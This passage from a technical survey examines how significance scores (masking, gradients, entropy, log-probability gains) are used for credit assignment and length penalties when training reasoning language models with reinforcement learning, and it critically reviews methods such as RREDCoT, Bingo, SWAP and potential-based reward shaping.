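The main training experiment compared *RREDCoT* with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could generate up to 25,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.2 | 42.9 | 26.7 | 90.6 | 78.1 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 60.0 | 44.2 | 91.5 | 80.4 |
| *RREDCoT* | 90.8 | 58.3 | 47.5 | 93.5 | 82.3 |

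*RREDCoT* did better on four of the five benchmarks and slightly worse on AIME 2025. Each of the three AIME sets has only 30 problems, with eight outputs per problem. Out of 240 outputs per set, *RREDCoT* had 4 fewer correct on AIME 2025, and 14 and 8 more on the other two. The paper reports neither repeated training seeds nor confidence intervals, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

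The *RREDCoT* and GRPO runs differed in more than credit assignment. GRPO used twice the learning rate because it did worse at the lower one. *RREDCoT* seems to have taken its overall reward from the probability of the reference answer, while GRPO used a checker. *RREDCoT* also took 1.5 to 2 times as much compute to train as GRPO.

### Masking parts of the trace

Another group of methods measures how much the policy's own final answer depends on each part of the trace. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, replace a span of reasoning with padding tokens of the same length and measure the drop in the answer's log-probability:

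importance = log π(answer | trace) − log π(answer | trace with the span masked)

The rest of the trace stays fixed, so the policy cannot recover from losing a span. A simple program finds up to ten spans per output, mainly calculations and sentences. The method rescales their importance within each output to weights between 0.5 and 4, and multiplies each token's advantage by its weight.

Khandoga and colleagues trained three small models on GSM8K, with three random seeds each. Their controls gave tokens random weights or reversed the scores so that the most important spans got the lowest weights. The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

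| Model | Masking scores | Uniform (DAPO) | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The gains over uniform credit are small, and only the one for Qwen2.5-3B is statistically significant (p = 0.002). Reversing the scores gave the worst results for all three models, which is better evidence that the scores carry useful information. The random weights varied from token to token, so they are a weaker control than shuffled scores would be. The masking made each training step take 32–74% longer.

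Khandoga and colleagues examined 13,737 spans. Chains of calculations were about 11 times as common among the most important spans as among the least important, while phrases that set up an equation were about a third as common. *Thought Anchors* also found that calculations scored highly when it forced the model to answer early, but planning sentences scored higher under resampling. Masking therefore seems to identify the text the policy uses to state its answer, and to undervalue the decisions that led to that text.

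Because the complete running example repeats content, all its raw scores are close to 0, as with leave-one-out, but the rescaling would still give the highest score eight times the weight of the lowest.

Masking scores can also make misplaced blame worse. For example, the wrong output that answers 4 shares s1 to s3 with the correct one. Its answer depends on the cycle found in s2, so s2 could get a high weight. Because the output's advantage is negative, training would then push the policy away from s2, a correct step, more strongly than GRPO does.

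### Gradients

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared masking with a cheaper method based on gradients. Their masking score is the KL divergence between the policy's predictions over its answer before and after a token is replaced with padding. A low score gives a useful guarantee. If p is the original distribution and q the one after masking, then for any set of answers that a checker would accept,

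|p(accepted) − q(accepted)| ≤ √(KL / 2)

If the divergence is 0.02, masking the token can change the chance of an accepted answer by at most 0.10. A high score is less informative because the divergence, as in *Thought Anchors*, does not show whether masking raises or lowers that chance.

Masking every token in turn takes one forward pass per token. The gradient version adds a little random noise to all the token embeddings at once and measures the resulting divergence in the answer. One backward pass then gives the gradient of this divergence with respect to each embedding, and the score of token t is

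importance = |gradientₜ · embeddingₜ|

This is a first-order approximation, so it may be inaccurate where removing a token entirely has a very different effect from disturbing it slightly.

To test the scores, Li, Kang and colleagues replaced tokens in 500 traces with the policy's second choice and let the policy finish from there. They counted a token as critical if replacing it changed the final answer from right to wrong. Both of their scores ranked more critical tokens near the top than entropy did, and the masking score ranked the most. Because the policy can rewrite everything after the replacement, this test checks the scores more independently than another masking test would.

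They also used each score to weight tokens in GRPO. The accuracy columns average results from five mathematics benchmarks, including some that count a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds.

| Token weights | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Training time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 1.0× |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | – |
| Entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 | – |
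| Gradient | 53.2 | 59.2 | 1.4× |
| Masking | 53.7 | 59.5 | 4.2× |

The gradient score provides most of the benefit of masking with much less compute. However, these outputs were at most 1,024 tokens long, far shorter than the traces in which redundant reasoning is a serious problem.

These results weaken *RREDCoT*'s argument that such weights are redundant because gradient descent already favours the same tokens. Both masking methods reportedly improve performance, although neither uses the reference answer to compute its weights. The reference answer still affects training through the advantage, which determines whether training reinforces or discourages the heavily weighted tokens.

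*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) scores segments with integrated gradients. This technique moves the input gradually from a neutral baseline to the real text and adds up the gradients along the way. Each token gets a positive or negative contribution to the answer, and these contributions sum to the total change in the model's output.

The method computes two scores for each segment. Attribution strength is the overall size of the tokens' contributions, and direction consistency measures how far those contributions share the same sign. The method keeps segments with high strength and moderate consistency, on the grounds that a mixture of signs indicates reflection. In the running example, this might favour s4, which rejects one remainder and adopts another, over s5, which only supports the answer.

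The researchers report that training only on the selected segments improved accuracy and made outputs more efficient across several models and datasets. They used supervised fine-tuning on existing traces. In reinforcement learning, the policy would keep generating new traces, and the program would have to score each one.

### Entropy and attention

Entropy is the cheapest of these scores, because the policy already computes the probabilities it needs when it writes the trace. For the token at position t, it is

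Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The entropy formula does not use the answer, which is why entropy matches critical tokens less closely. Scoring by entropy still improved on GRPO by 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, half the gain from masking. It may help because a decision can only matter where the policy has alternatives.

Attention weights show how strongly the model draws on earlier tokens as it writes later ones. Li, Kang and colleagues describe related work that finds recurring patterns in attention and gives more credit to the tokens in them. Attention is also linked to the answer indirectly, and the attention measures in *Thought Anchors* matched the resampling results only weakly.

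### When the answer's probability misleads

If the policy can guess the answer from the prompt, reasoning can raise the answer's log-probability only a little. Log-probabilities cannot exceed 0, so the best-so-far gains in a trace can add up to at most −ℓ₀. This limit is 1.61 for the running example, where the answer starts at a probability of 0.20, but only 0.11 for a multiple-choice question where it starts at 0.90, however much the reasoning does to establish the answer.

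For questions about images, Wang and colleagues measure guessability directly by comparing the answer's probability given the real image with its probability given a blank one. They reduce the reward if the difference is small. In single runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy from 56.1% to 59.0%, although accuracy on chart questions fell slightly.

Poor calibration is harder to correct. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. A badly calibrated policy may become more confident in the reference answer for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an invalid step earns credit whenever it raises the answer's probability. In the running example, the sentence "problems like this usually come out as 1" could raise that probability.

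The form of the answer also affects the score. A policy that is about to write 8/5 may give a low probability to 1.6, so a good step can appear to have no effect. To address this, Wang and colleagues had a larger model generate up to five equivalent forms of each answer and scored the most probable one. Accuracy on MATH rose from 60.5% to 61.4%.

Listing equivalent forms doesn't help when a task has many different correct answers, as in programming, where two working programs may share little text. *RREDCoT* names constraint satisfaction problems as a case where its method doesn't straightforwardly apply. An answer from the policy itself could replace the reference. *RREDCoT* tests this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which did better than published models trained with GRPO from the same starting point on three benchmarks and worse on two. The approach provides no scores for problems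 that the policy always gets wrong, because it needs a correct answer from the policy.

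## Using significance scores to place length penalties

A significance score affects training only when it enters the reward or the advantage. To shorten traces, researchers use scores to penalize redundant text more than necessary text. They do this by counting low-scoring tokens, dividing a penalty unevenly among segments, or reducing the credit for low-scoring steps. Shorter traces with the same accuracy don't prove that the scores found the redundant text, because a uniform penalty can also shorten traces a great deal without lowering average accuracy.

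### Counting insignificant tokens

Bingo, the method in *Not All Tokens Matter*, starts from the compression classifier described earlier, which gives each token a probability of being worth keeping. Tokens with a probability below 0.5 count as insignificant. Let N be the number of insignificant tokens in an output and N_ref the number in a reference output. The length term is

c = cos(N / N_ref), or 0 if N / N_ref exceeds π/2

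and a correct output earns 5(1 + c). The value of c is 1 if there are no insignificant tokens, 0.88 at half the reference count, 0.54 at the reference count and 0 from about 1.57 times that count. Cutting the count from the reference level to half of it therefore gains 0.34, while removing the other half gains only 0.12. The pressure weakens as the padding disappears.

A wrong output earns

5(c − 1) + min(0, s − 5)

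where s depends on the number of significant tokens, M, relative to the number in the reference output. The program fits a line to recent training accuracy and calls its slope k. While k is at least 2.5, s = k · M / M_ref, so a wrong output loses less if it contains more significant tokens. The idea is that long attempts help the policy to discover solutions early in training. Once k first falls below 2.5, the program starts a counter t, and s becomes −0.5 · t · M / M_ref whenever k is below the threshold. (The threshold is presumably in percentage points per step, a pace that training could keep up only briefly.)

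The penalty from the second formula has no upper limit. When t reaches 20, a wrong output with the reference number of significant tokens loses 10 points for them, as many as the best correct output can receive. It can lose at most 5 points for its insignificant tokens. Significant tokens are therefore fully protected only in correct outputs, where they are never penalized.

PPO receives one reward for the whole output. The classifier scores individual tokens, but the reward depends only on the two totals, so the policy has to learn which tokens to drop by comparing many outputs. Suppose 45 of the 150 tokens in each segment of the running example are insignificant. Deleting the recheck in s6 lowers the count of insignificant tokens from 270 to 225, and so does deleting 45 linking words scattered across the trace. The reward rises by the same amount in both cases, although the first deletion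 removes 150 tokens and the second removes 45.

#### Results

On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Bingo reached 82.2% accuracy with an average of 894 tokens, compared with 81.4% and 2,771 tokens after ordinary PPO. *Not All Tokens Matter* also tested length rewards from five earlier methods in the same PPO code. One averaged 991 tokens but scored only 74.4%, while the most accurate scored 82.6% but used 2,395 tokens.

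These figures come from one output per problem with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The advantage persisted with three sampled outputs and a limit of 32,768 tokens, where Bingo scored 85.1% with 1,114 tokens and PPO scored 82.3% with 2,694. The advantage was less consistent for a 7-billion-parameter model, where Bingo's outputs were only 9% shorter than PPO's on MATH-500 but 20–60% shorter on the other three benchmarks, with similar or better accuracy.

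The share of significant tokens on MATH-500 rose from 71% to 75%. If the first figure describes PPO's outputs and the second Bingo's, the average number of significant tokens fell from about 1,970 to 670, and the number of insignificant ones from about 800 to 220. Roughly 70% of the tokens Bingo saved were therefore ones its own classifier would classify as significant. Bingo greatly shortened the outputs, but it cut insignificant tokens only slightly more heavily than significant ones.

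The ablation is mixed too. One version of the reward penalizes only insignificant tokens, and another treats significant and insignificant tokens alike. Neither appears to include the changing treatment of significant tokens.

| Benchmark | Penalty on insignificant tokens only | Penalty without the distinction |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81.4%, 1,734 tokens | 79.8%, 1,666 tokens |
| GSM8K | 86.7%, 742 tokens | 86.6%, 604 tokens |
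| TheoremQA | 36.0%, 2,841 tokens | 36.9%, 2,328 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0%, 5,138 tokens | 26.7%, 5,702 tokens |

Dropping the distinction made outputs nearly a fifth shorter on GSM8K and on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions. Accuracy was almost the same on GSM8K and slightly higher on TheoremQA. The distinction seems to help on MATH-500 and AIME, but the large gap on AIME is four problems out of 30. Combining the changing treatment with the significance-based penalty matters more than the distinction does. On MATH-500, outputs were 2,204 tokens long with the changing treatment alone, 1,734 with the significance-based penalty alone, and 894 with both.

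#### The theorem

*Not All Tokens Matter* uses a theorem to argue that its reward is better than a penalty on every token. The proof relies on the assumption questioned earlier, that each insignificant token carries almost no information about the answer, here at most ε. It concludes that deleting all the insignificant tokens from a trace of T tokens loses at most T · ε of information. It then drops the factor T without explanation and claims that the error rate rises by at most ε.

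The difference is large. For a trace of 500 tokens with an ε of 0.002 bits, the bound on the lost information is one bit, enough to turn a certain yes-or-no answer into a 50% guess. The proof cites Fano's inequality for this step, but that inequality gives a lower limit on the error rate for a given amount of missing information, and the proof needs an upper limit. The sum also requires a limit on what each token adds to the earlier ones, not just on each token by itself as the proof assumes, because two tokens that reveal nothing separately can determine the answer together.

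The theorem then compares two rewards:

R_all = correctness − λ · (number of tokens)

R_insig = correctness − λ · (number of insignificant tokens)

The paper concludes that R_insig has a higher expected value than the reward that penalizes every token. This is true for any policy that writes significant tokens, because R_insig penalizes only the insignificant ones. With λ = 0.0001, the same 900-token trace with 270 insignificant tokens gets 0.91 when every token is penalized and 0.973 under R_insig. The result would hold even if the classifier labelled tokens at random. Giving every output an extra point would also raise the expected reward without improving the policy. A useful theorem would compare the policies that result from training on each reward, for example by their accuracy at the same length.

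### Dividing a penalty among segments

SWAP, the step-penalty method of Li and colleagues, applies its penalty to particular places in the trace. It cuts the trace into segments of about 350 tokens, extending each to the next line break, with at most 25 segments. The policy writes 16 outputs for each problem, and the median length of the correct ones becomes the target. An output of length L above the target gets a total penalty, or penalty mass, of

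P = λ · (L − target) / target

The method then divides P among the segments using the plain gain gₖ, the change in the answer's log-probability across segment k:

wₖ = exp(−gₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ / τ)

Segment k receives a penalty of P · wₖ. A segment with a large gain gets a small share of P, and the temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are. P depends on the typical length of a correct solution, which allows longer solutions to hard problems.

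Suppose the target for the running example is 600 tokens and λ and τ are both 1. For the 900-token trace, P is 300/600, or 0.5. The table uses the gains calculated on the assumption that a forced answer is correct as often as a full continuation. The step reward is the best-so-far gain minus the penalty.

| Segment | Plain gain | Share of penalty | Penalty | Step reward | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
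| s1, restatement | 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 1.00 |
| s2, cycle | +1.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | +1.07 | 1.18 |
| s3, slip | −0.69 | 0.36 | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0.57 |
| s4, correction | +1.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | +0.38 | 0.81 |
| s5, conclusion | +0.05 | 0.17 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.68 |
| s6, recheck | 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.82 |

The discovery and the correction get a third of the penalty they would get from an even split. The slip gets the largest share, and the redundant recheck gets 0.18, barely more than the even share of 0.17. SWAP forces the policy to answer at each cut, so the other set of gains from the previous section is more realistic. With those gains, the slip gets 0.65 of the penalty and the recheck only 0.11. Lowering τ doesn't help, because it concentrates the penalty further on the slip. The formula penalizes harmful text more than redundant text, so redundant segments get most of the penalty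 only in traces without large negative gains.

#### From step rewards to advantages

The final column of the table depends on two more operations. The method normalizes the step rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation across the correct outputs in the group. Each token then gets the sum of the normalized rewards from its own segment to the end of the trace. For a correct output, the combined advantage is

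A = (outcome advantage) + 0.3 · (sum of normalized step rewards from here on)

A wrong output gets only its outcome advantage, with no step rewards or length penalties. The table uses an assumed outcome advantage of 1 and, for simplicity, a mean and standard deviation computed from this trace alone.

Summing over later segments credits an early choice for what it leads to, but it also makes the penalty less targeted. The advantage of the correction in s4 includes the below-average rewards of s5 and s6, so it ends up about the same as the recheck's, 0.81 against 0.82. Splitting P evenly would change no segment's advantage by more than about 0.05. The example understates the effect of the penalty because the gains in it are unusually large. Li and colleagues found that only 4% of real segments had a gain above 0.5.

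Subtracting the mean also discourages extra segments even when P is 0, because a segment with a below-average reward lowers the advantage of everything before it. This may partly explain why the version without a length penalty still shortened traces to 5,726 tokens. Another cause could be the 12,000-token limit on outputs during training, since plain GRPO also settled at around 5,500 tokens.

#### Uniform and weighted penalties

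In the comparison described earlier, weighting the penalty instead of splitting it evenly shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces from 4,676 tokens to 3,486, with average accuracy unchanged at 53.4%. The weighted version scored higher on four of the five benchmarks, by one percentage point or less. On the 2025 AIME, the weighted version scored 23.3%, compared with 25.4% for the even split and 23.5% for the model before training. The gap between the two versions is about ten outputs out of 480 (16 for each of 30 problems).

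An output gets the same total penalty under either scheme, so the extra shortening comes from how SWAP divides the penalty. It is harder to tell whether this division also protects accuracy, because the two models wrote traces of different lengths. A fair test would strengthen the even penalty until its traces were as short as SWAP's. In one rough comparison at similar lengths, SWAP with a different setting scored about 26.2% on the 2025 AIME using roughly 5,800 tokens, about four correct outputs more than the even split, which scored 25.4% using 6,163.

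Two other versions show the limits of step rewards. The version without an outcome reward averaged 45.4% accuracy, below the untrained model's 47.7%. The version with a fixed penalty for every segment shortened traces to 2,250 tokens but lowered accuracy to 49.1%, with large losses on AIME problems.

Segment length also affects the results. When Li and colleagues reduced it from 350 tokens to 150, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 86.5% to 83.6%. They suggest that short segments distort the estimates of importance, which fits the earlier observation that several short steps may be needed before the answer becomes more likely. When they increased the length from 350 tokens to 650, traces for the 2024 AIME grew from 4,915 tokens to 7,658 and accuracy fell from 33.9% to 29.0%. A longer segment is more likely to mix necessary and redundant text, which makes it harder to penalize only the redundant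 part.

The factor of 0.3 controls the strength of the step-level signal. On MATH-500, raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 cut the average trace length from 3,374 tokens to 1,868 while accuracy stayed above 87.5%. Above about 0.4, accuracy fell sharply on the AIME problems, so a strong penalty can hurt accuracy even when the significance scores are good. Raising the factor from 0.7 to 1.0 shortened traces for the 2025 AIME only from 1,455 tokens to 1,318, and accuracy stayed low.

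With a 7-billion-parameter model, SWAP averaged 66.8% with 4,072 tokens. Laser-D, a competing method that adjusts a whole-output length reward to the difficulty of the problem, averaged 66.7% with 4,573. With its step-level penalties, SWAP used 51% fewer tokens than the untrained model but only 11% fewer than Laser-D, the stronger baseline.

Li and colleagues also found that the average gain per segment was higher after training, which they take as evidence that the policy dropped low-value steps. This evidence is weak because halving the number of segments doubles the average gain if the total gain stays the same, whichever segments the policy dropped.

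### Segment length as a substitute for significance

*Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* weights its penalty by segment length alone, without measuring what each segment contributes, in a method called Group Relative Segment Penalization. The paper takes traces from four open reasoning models and sorts segments of up to 300 tokens into five groups by length. Wrong outputs generally contained more segments than correct ones, and the difference was greatest for short segments. The ratio between the two counts varied less with segment length in the stronger models.

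This pattern may not mean that short segments are harmful, because the comparison pools outputs across problems, and harder problems tend to produce both more reasoning and more wrong answers. Correct and wrong outputs for the same problem might look more alike.

The method nevertheless penalizes short segments more heavily. For each length group, it counts the segments in an output and calculates how many standard deviations, zₖ, the count lies above the average for outputs to the same problem. The reward is

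r = correctness − 0.005 · Σₖ wₖ · zₖ

with weights wₖ that fall from 1.20 for the shortest group to 1.00 for the longest. In the running example, all six segments are 150 tokens long and fall into the same group. The method therefore penalizes the correction in s4 exactly as much as the recheck in s6.

In tests on a 14-billion-parameter model, the savings were small. The table averages results over three sets of mathematics problems.

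| Training method | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce (a basic policy-gradient method) | 64.8%, 3,513 tokens | 64.7%, 3,477 tokens |
| GRPO | 64.9%, 3,643 tokens | 64.6%, 3,427 tokens |

The traces became 1% and 6% shorter. On the hardest set they became 5% and 8% shorter, and accuracy rose by 1.4 points with Reinforce but fell by 1.6 with GRPO. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* also reports tests on 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, in which accuracy hardly changed and the saving could grow with model size.

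With Reinforce, the model wrote about 27 segments per trace without a penalty and 21 with the segment penalty. Two penalties on total length led to about 52 and 142 segments, mostly short ones, and the second made the average trace 43% longer than it was without a penalty. Penalizing total length can apparently push a policy towards many brief attempts, which a penalty per segment directly counters.

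To test the weights, the researchers reversed them so that long segments got the larger penalty. With Reinforce, accuracy under the reversed weights rose faster at first and then collapsed, while under the original weights it improved steadily. They conclude that favouring long segments makes training more stable. But the two settings differ very little. If a correct answer earns 1, one standard deviation more of the shortest segments lowers the reward by 0.006 under the original weights and 0.005 under the reversed ones. With GRPO, the reversed weights did not cause a collapse. With such a small change in weights, the difference in results could easily be chance variation between training runs, and a version with equal weights would be a better control.

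### Rewarding progress and charging for length along the way

SWAP scores progress by the probability of the reference answer. Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, use completions that a checker can verify, so that effective steps earn a reward and ineffective ones a penalty. The method, called VSRM, places these rewards at the ends of the steps:

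[…, r₁, …, r₂, …, outcome reward + format reward]

Every other position in the list is 0. Each reward is applied at the step it is for, and any algorithm that accepts intermediate rewards, such as PPO, can use the list without modification. Bingo applies its reward only at the end of the output.

VSRM's final reward has no separate term for length. If a step's reward were exactly the change in continuation value, it would discourage the slip in s3 but not directly discourage the recheck in s6. Verified progress can distinguish useful text from harmful text, but the policy will keep writing redundant text unless the reward penalizes it.

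*SHAPE* (2026) adds such a cost through a discount factor, a number that shrinks the value of what comes later. Its discount γₖ falls linearly from 1 towards a fixed minimum as segment k gets longer. In the standard form of reward shaping, the segment would earn

γₖ · V(k) − V(k−1) = [V(k) − V(k−1)] − (1 − γₖ) · V(k)

The first bracket is the change in continuation value, and the last term penalizes length. Suppose γ is 0.98 for a segment of 150 tokens. The recheck then receives −0.02 × 0.95, or −0.019, while the restatement in s1 receives −0.02 × 0.20, or −0.004. The penalty is larger when the policy is already likely to succeed, which is when more reasoning is least likely to help.

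Unlike ordinary reward shaping, a discount that varies with length can change which policy is optimal. *SHAPE* therefore proves that correct solutions earn more total reward than wrong ones, whatever their length. The proof addresses the risk that a policy could gain by giving short wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the length penalty falls on the right segments.

### Testing significance apart from length

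To show that the scores themselves matter, an experiment has to change their placement and keep everything else the same. SWAP's comparison with an evenly split penalty comes closest, because it keeps the total penalty for a given output fixed. Removing the distinction in Bingo changes both the target of the penalty and its strength, because a different number of tokens counts towards it. Group Relative Segment Penalization does not measure a segment's contribution, so it has no such scores to test. None of these comparisons uses the shuffled scores suggested earlier.

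Deleting text from finished traces avoids the problem of different training runs. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, used this test on a score that works quite differently from a log-probability gain. For each step, they make a copy of the model and train the copy to be less likely to write that step after the text before it. A second term in the training loss keeps its predictions on other traces close to the original's. They also force the original model to answer just before the step, and record how likely each model is to give that answer:

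score = |log π_original(answer | earlier text) − log π_altered(answer | earlier text)|

Both log-probabilities are averaged over the answer's tokens. A large change suggests that the computation behind the step also supports the answer. This measure could credit a preparatory step before it has made the answer more likely. Li, Bai and colleagues think scores such as SWAP's fall short on such steps.

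They took 50 correct traces from a 7-billion-parameter model, deleted increasing shares of the lowest-scoring steps and had the model answer from what was left. They always hid the step that stated the final answer, so the model could not copy it. Accuracy stayed higher than when they chose the steps by entropy or attention, particularly when they deleted a large share. This is more direct evidence about significance than a shorter trace after training. However, the sample is small, and they did not compare their scores with the answer log-probability gain that they criticize.

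Unlearning a high-scoring step changed the model's answers much more often than unlearning a low-scoring one. They also tested the altered models on 25 unrelated problems to check for a general decline, and accuracy was similar in both cases. Like the KL-based scores described earlier, this score has no sign, so the slip in s3 could receive a high value and be protected from the length penalty.

Altering a model for every step would be far too slow during reinforcement learning. Li, Bai and colleagues therefore scored 1,000 correct traces in advance, labelled the top 40% of steps as important and trained a 4-billion-parameter classifier to predict the labels. During training, a correct output earns 1 minus a length penalty of at most 0.15. The classifier then changes the resulting advantage step by step:

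- If the output's advantage is positive, unimportant steps get only part of it (70% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 50% for the 7-billion-parameter one).
- If it is negative, important steps get 0 and unimportant ones get all of it.

In the group of four from the running example, the 900-token output has an advantage of about 0.57 under this scheme. Important steps keep that value, and unimportant ones get 0.40 with the smaller policy. A correct output can have a negative advantage if most of the group is also correct and shorter. The pressure to shorten it then applies only to the steps that the classifier labels unimportant.

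The method shortened outputs by up to 62% and raised average accuracy by up to 8.4 percentage points over the untrained models. On three benchmarks covering programming, science and general knowledge, outputs were 35–61% shorter, while accuracy improved for the smaller model and stayed close to its starting level for the larger one. As with Bingo and SWAP, these results reflect the combined effect of the scores, an ordinary length penalty and further training.

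For comparison, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) use no significance score in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*. They look for the first sentence at which a program can extract the correct answer from the trace. They first studied how the text after that point changed as a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, and found that words associated with checking became more common both before and after it. Successful outputs also repeated their answers more often than failed outputs for the same problem. Because GRPO gives every token in an output the same credit, it can reinforce this repetition.

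To fix this, they shorten the trace by cutting it near the point where the answer appears and having the policy finish with a final answer. They keep the shortened version only if the answer is still correct. Training then ranks it above the original. The update excludes the original's copy of the opening that both versions share, so the lower ranking affects only the text after the cut. They report shorter reasoning with similar performance in mathematics, science and programming.

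In the running example, the first correct answer appears in s5, so the edit would remove the recheck and protect everything before it. This is more precise than SWAP's weights and needs only a checker and some extra generation. But the edit would also keep the restatement in s1 and the detour through s3 and s4, because they come before the answer. Significance scores have the most to add in that earlier text, and an experiment could measure their contribution by adding them to the edit.

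## Using significance scores to assign credit

A length penalty uses significance scores to decide what the policy should write less of. Scores can also decide which parts of a trace training should reinforce or discourage for their effect on the answer. There are three ways to do this:

- **Adding** gives each segment a reward of its own on top of the outcome reward R.
- **Redistributing** splits R into shares for the segments, and the shares add up to R.
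- **Weighting** leaves the rewards alone and multiplies each segment's advantage by a weight.

Each operation carries a different guarantee about what the policy will eventually learn. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) reserves the term "reward shaping" for addition, because the classical theorem on shaping applies directly only to that operation.

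### Adding rewards that cancel

Added rewards can easily teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a simplified version in which each move costs 1 and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating them forever.

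The same thing can happen in a trace if a developer rewards gains but ignores losses, because the policy then gets extra reward for making a mistake and correcting it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of added reward that avoids this. Let Φ be any fixed function that gives a number, called the potential, to each state. A move from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

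F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is zero in every final state, the policies that are best with the extra rewards are exactly those that were best without them.

The proof takes a few lines. Add up the discounted extra rewards from state s₀ to the final state s_T:

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The sum of the extra rewards therefore depends only on the state where the agent started. If Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s, the extra rewards change it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This subtracts the same number from the expected return of every action available in s, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too.

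In the bicycle example, a potential would charge 3 for the move back, and the loop would lose 2 instead of gaining 1.

#### Why the potential must end at zero

Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that no step follows the last one, so any potential added there stays in the total reward and can change which policy is best.

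Reasoning methods for language models normally set γ to 1, and the state is the whole text so far. Any rule that rewards segments according to that text therefore has the potential form, with Φ equal to the total bonus given so far. The theorem's only remaining condition is that every complete output for a given prompt must receive the same total bonus.

Suppose a faulty scorer raises a trace's potential from 0.20 to 0.90, and the finished trace is wrong. Its bonuses total 0.70, and they remain in its reward unless a final term subtracts the 0.90. Most of the rewards described earlier have no such term. For example, SWAP's combined advantage adds best-so-far gains whose total varies between outputs, so it changes the objective. This is partly deliberate, since SWAP also penalizes length.

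*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives up the guarantee to speed up learning, leaving the final potential above zero. If the final potential were zero, all attempts that miss the goal would have the same return, however close they came.

#### Continuation value as the potential

In the table for the running example, Φ is the continuation value and γ is 1. The final answer counts as part of s6, so that step receives the outcome reward of 1 minus the remaining potential of 0.95.

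| Segment | Potential before | Reward for the segment | Sum of rewards from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, restatement | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| s2, cycle | 0.20 | +0.40 | 0.80 |
| s3, slip | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| s4, correction | 0.30 | +0.60 | 0.70 |
| s5, conclusion | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.10 |
| s6, recheck and answer | 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.05 |

The rewards total 0.80, or 1 − 0.20. For a wrong output to the same prompt, they total −0.20, so the difference is still 1. If GRPO received only these totals, it would subtract the group mean and produce the same advantages of +1 and −1 as before, so the segment rewards would have no effect.

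They can have an effect if the algorithm credits each segment with the sum of rewards from that point on. This sum is R − Φ(text before the segment), so the potential acts as a baseline, a number that training subtracts from the return. A baseline b that depends only on the earlier text does not change the average update, because

Σₐ π(a) · b · ∇ log π(a) = b · ∇ Σₐ π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0

where the sum covers everything the policy might write next. Subtracting a good baseline does reduce the noise in the update, so the policy needs fewer samples.

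The slip still gets +0.40 in this trace because the policy recovered from it. But only 30% of continuations recover, and the other 70% give the slip 0 − 0.60 = −0.60. The average is 0.3 × 0.40 − 0.7 × 0.60 = −0.30, which is the slip's own reward in the table. So if Φ is the exact continuation value, crediting each segment with only its own reward gives the same average update with less noise.

With any other Φ, crediting segments with only their own rewards can update the policy in the wrong direction. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the potentials cancel only when the algorithm sums the rewards. For the same reason, it doesn't apply when the algorithm takes the minimum of the step rewards.

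*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial value estimates already include the potential. Shaping therefore helps such learners in the same way as better initial estimates would. GRPO keeps no value estimates, so shaping can't help it in this way.

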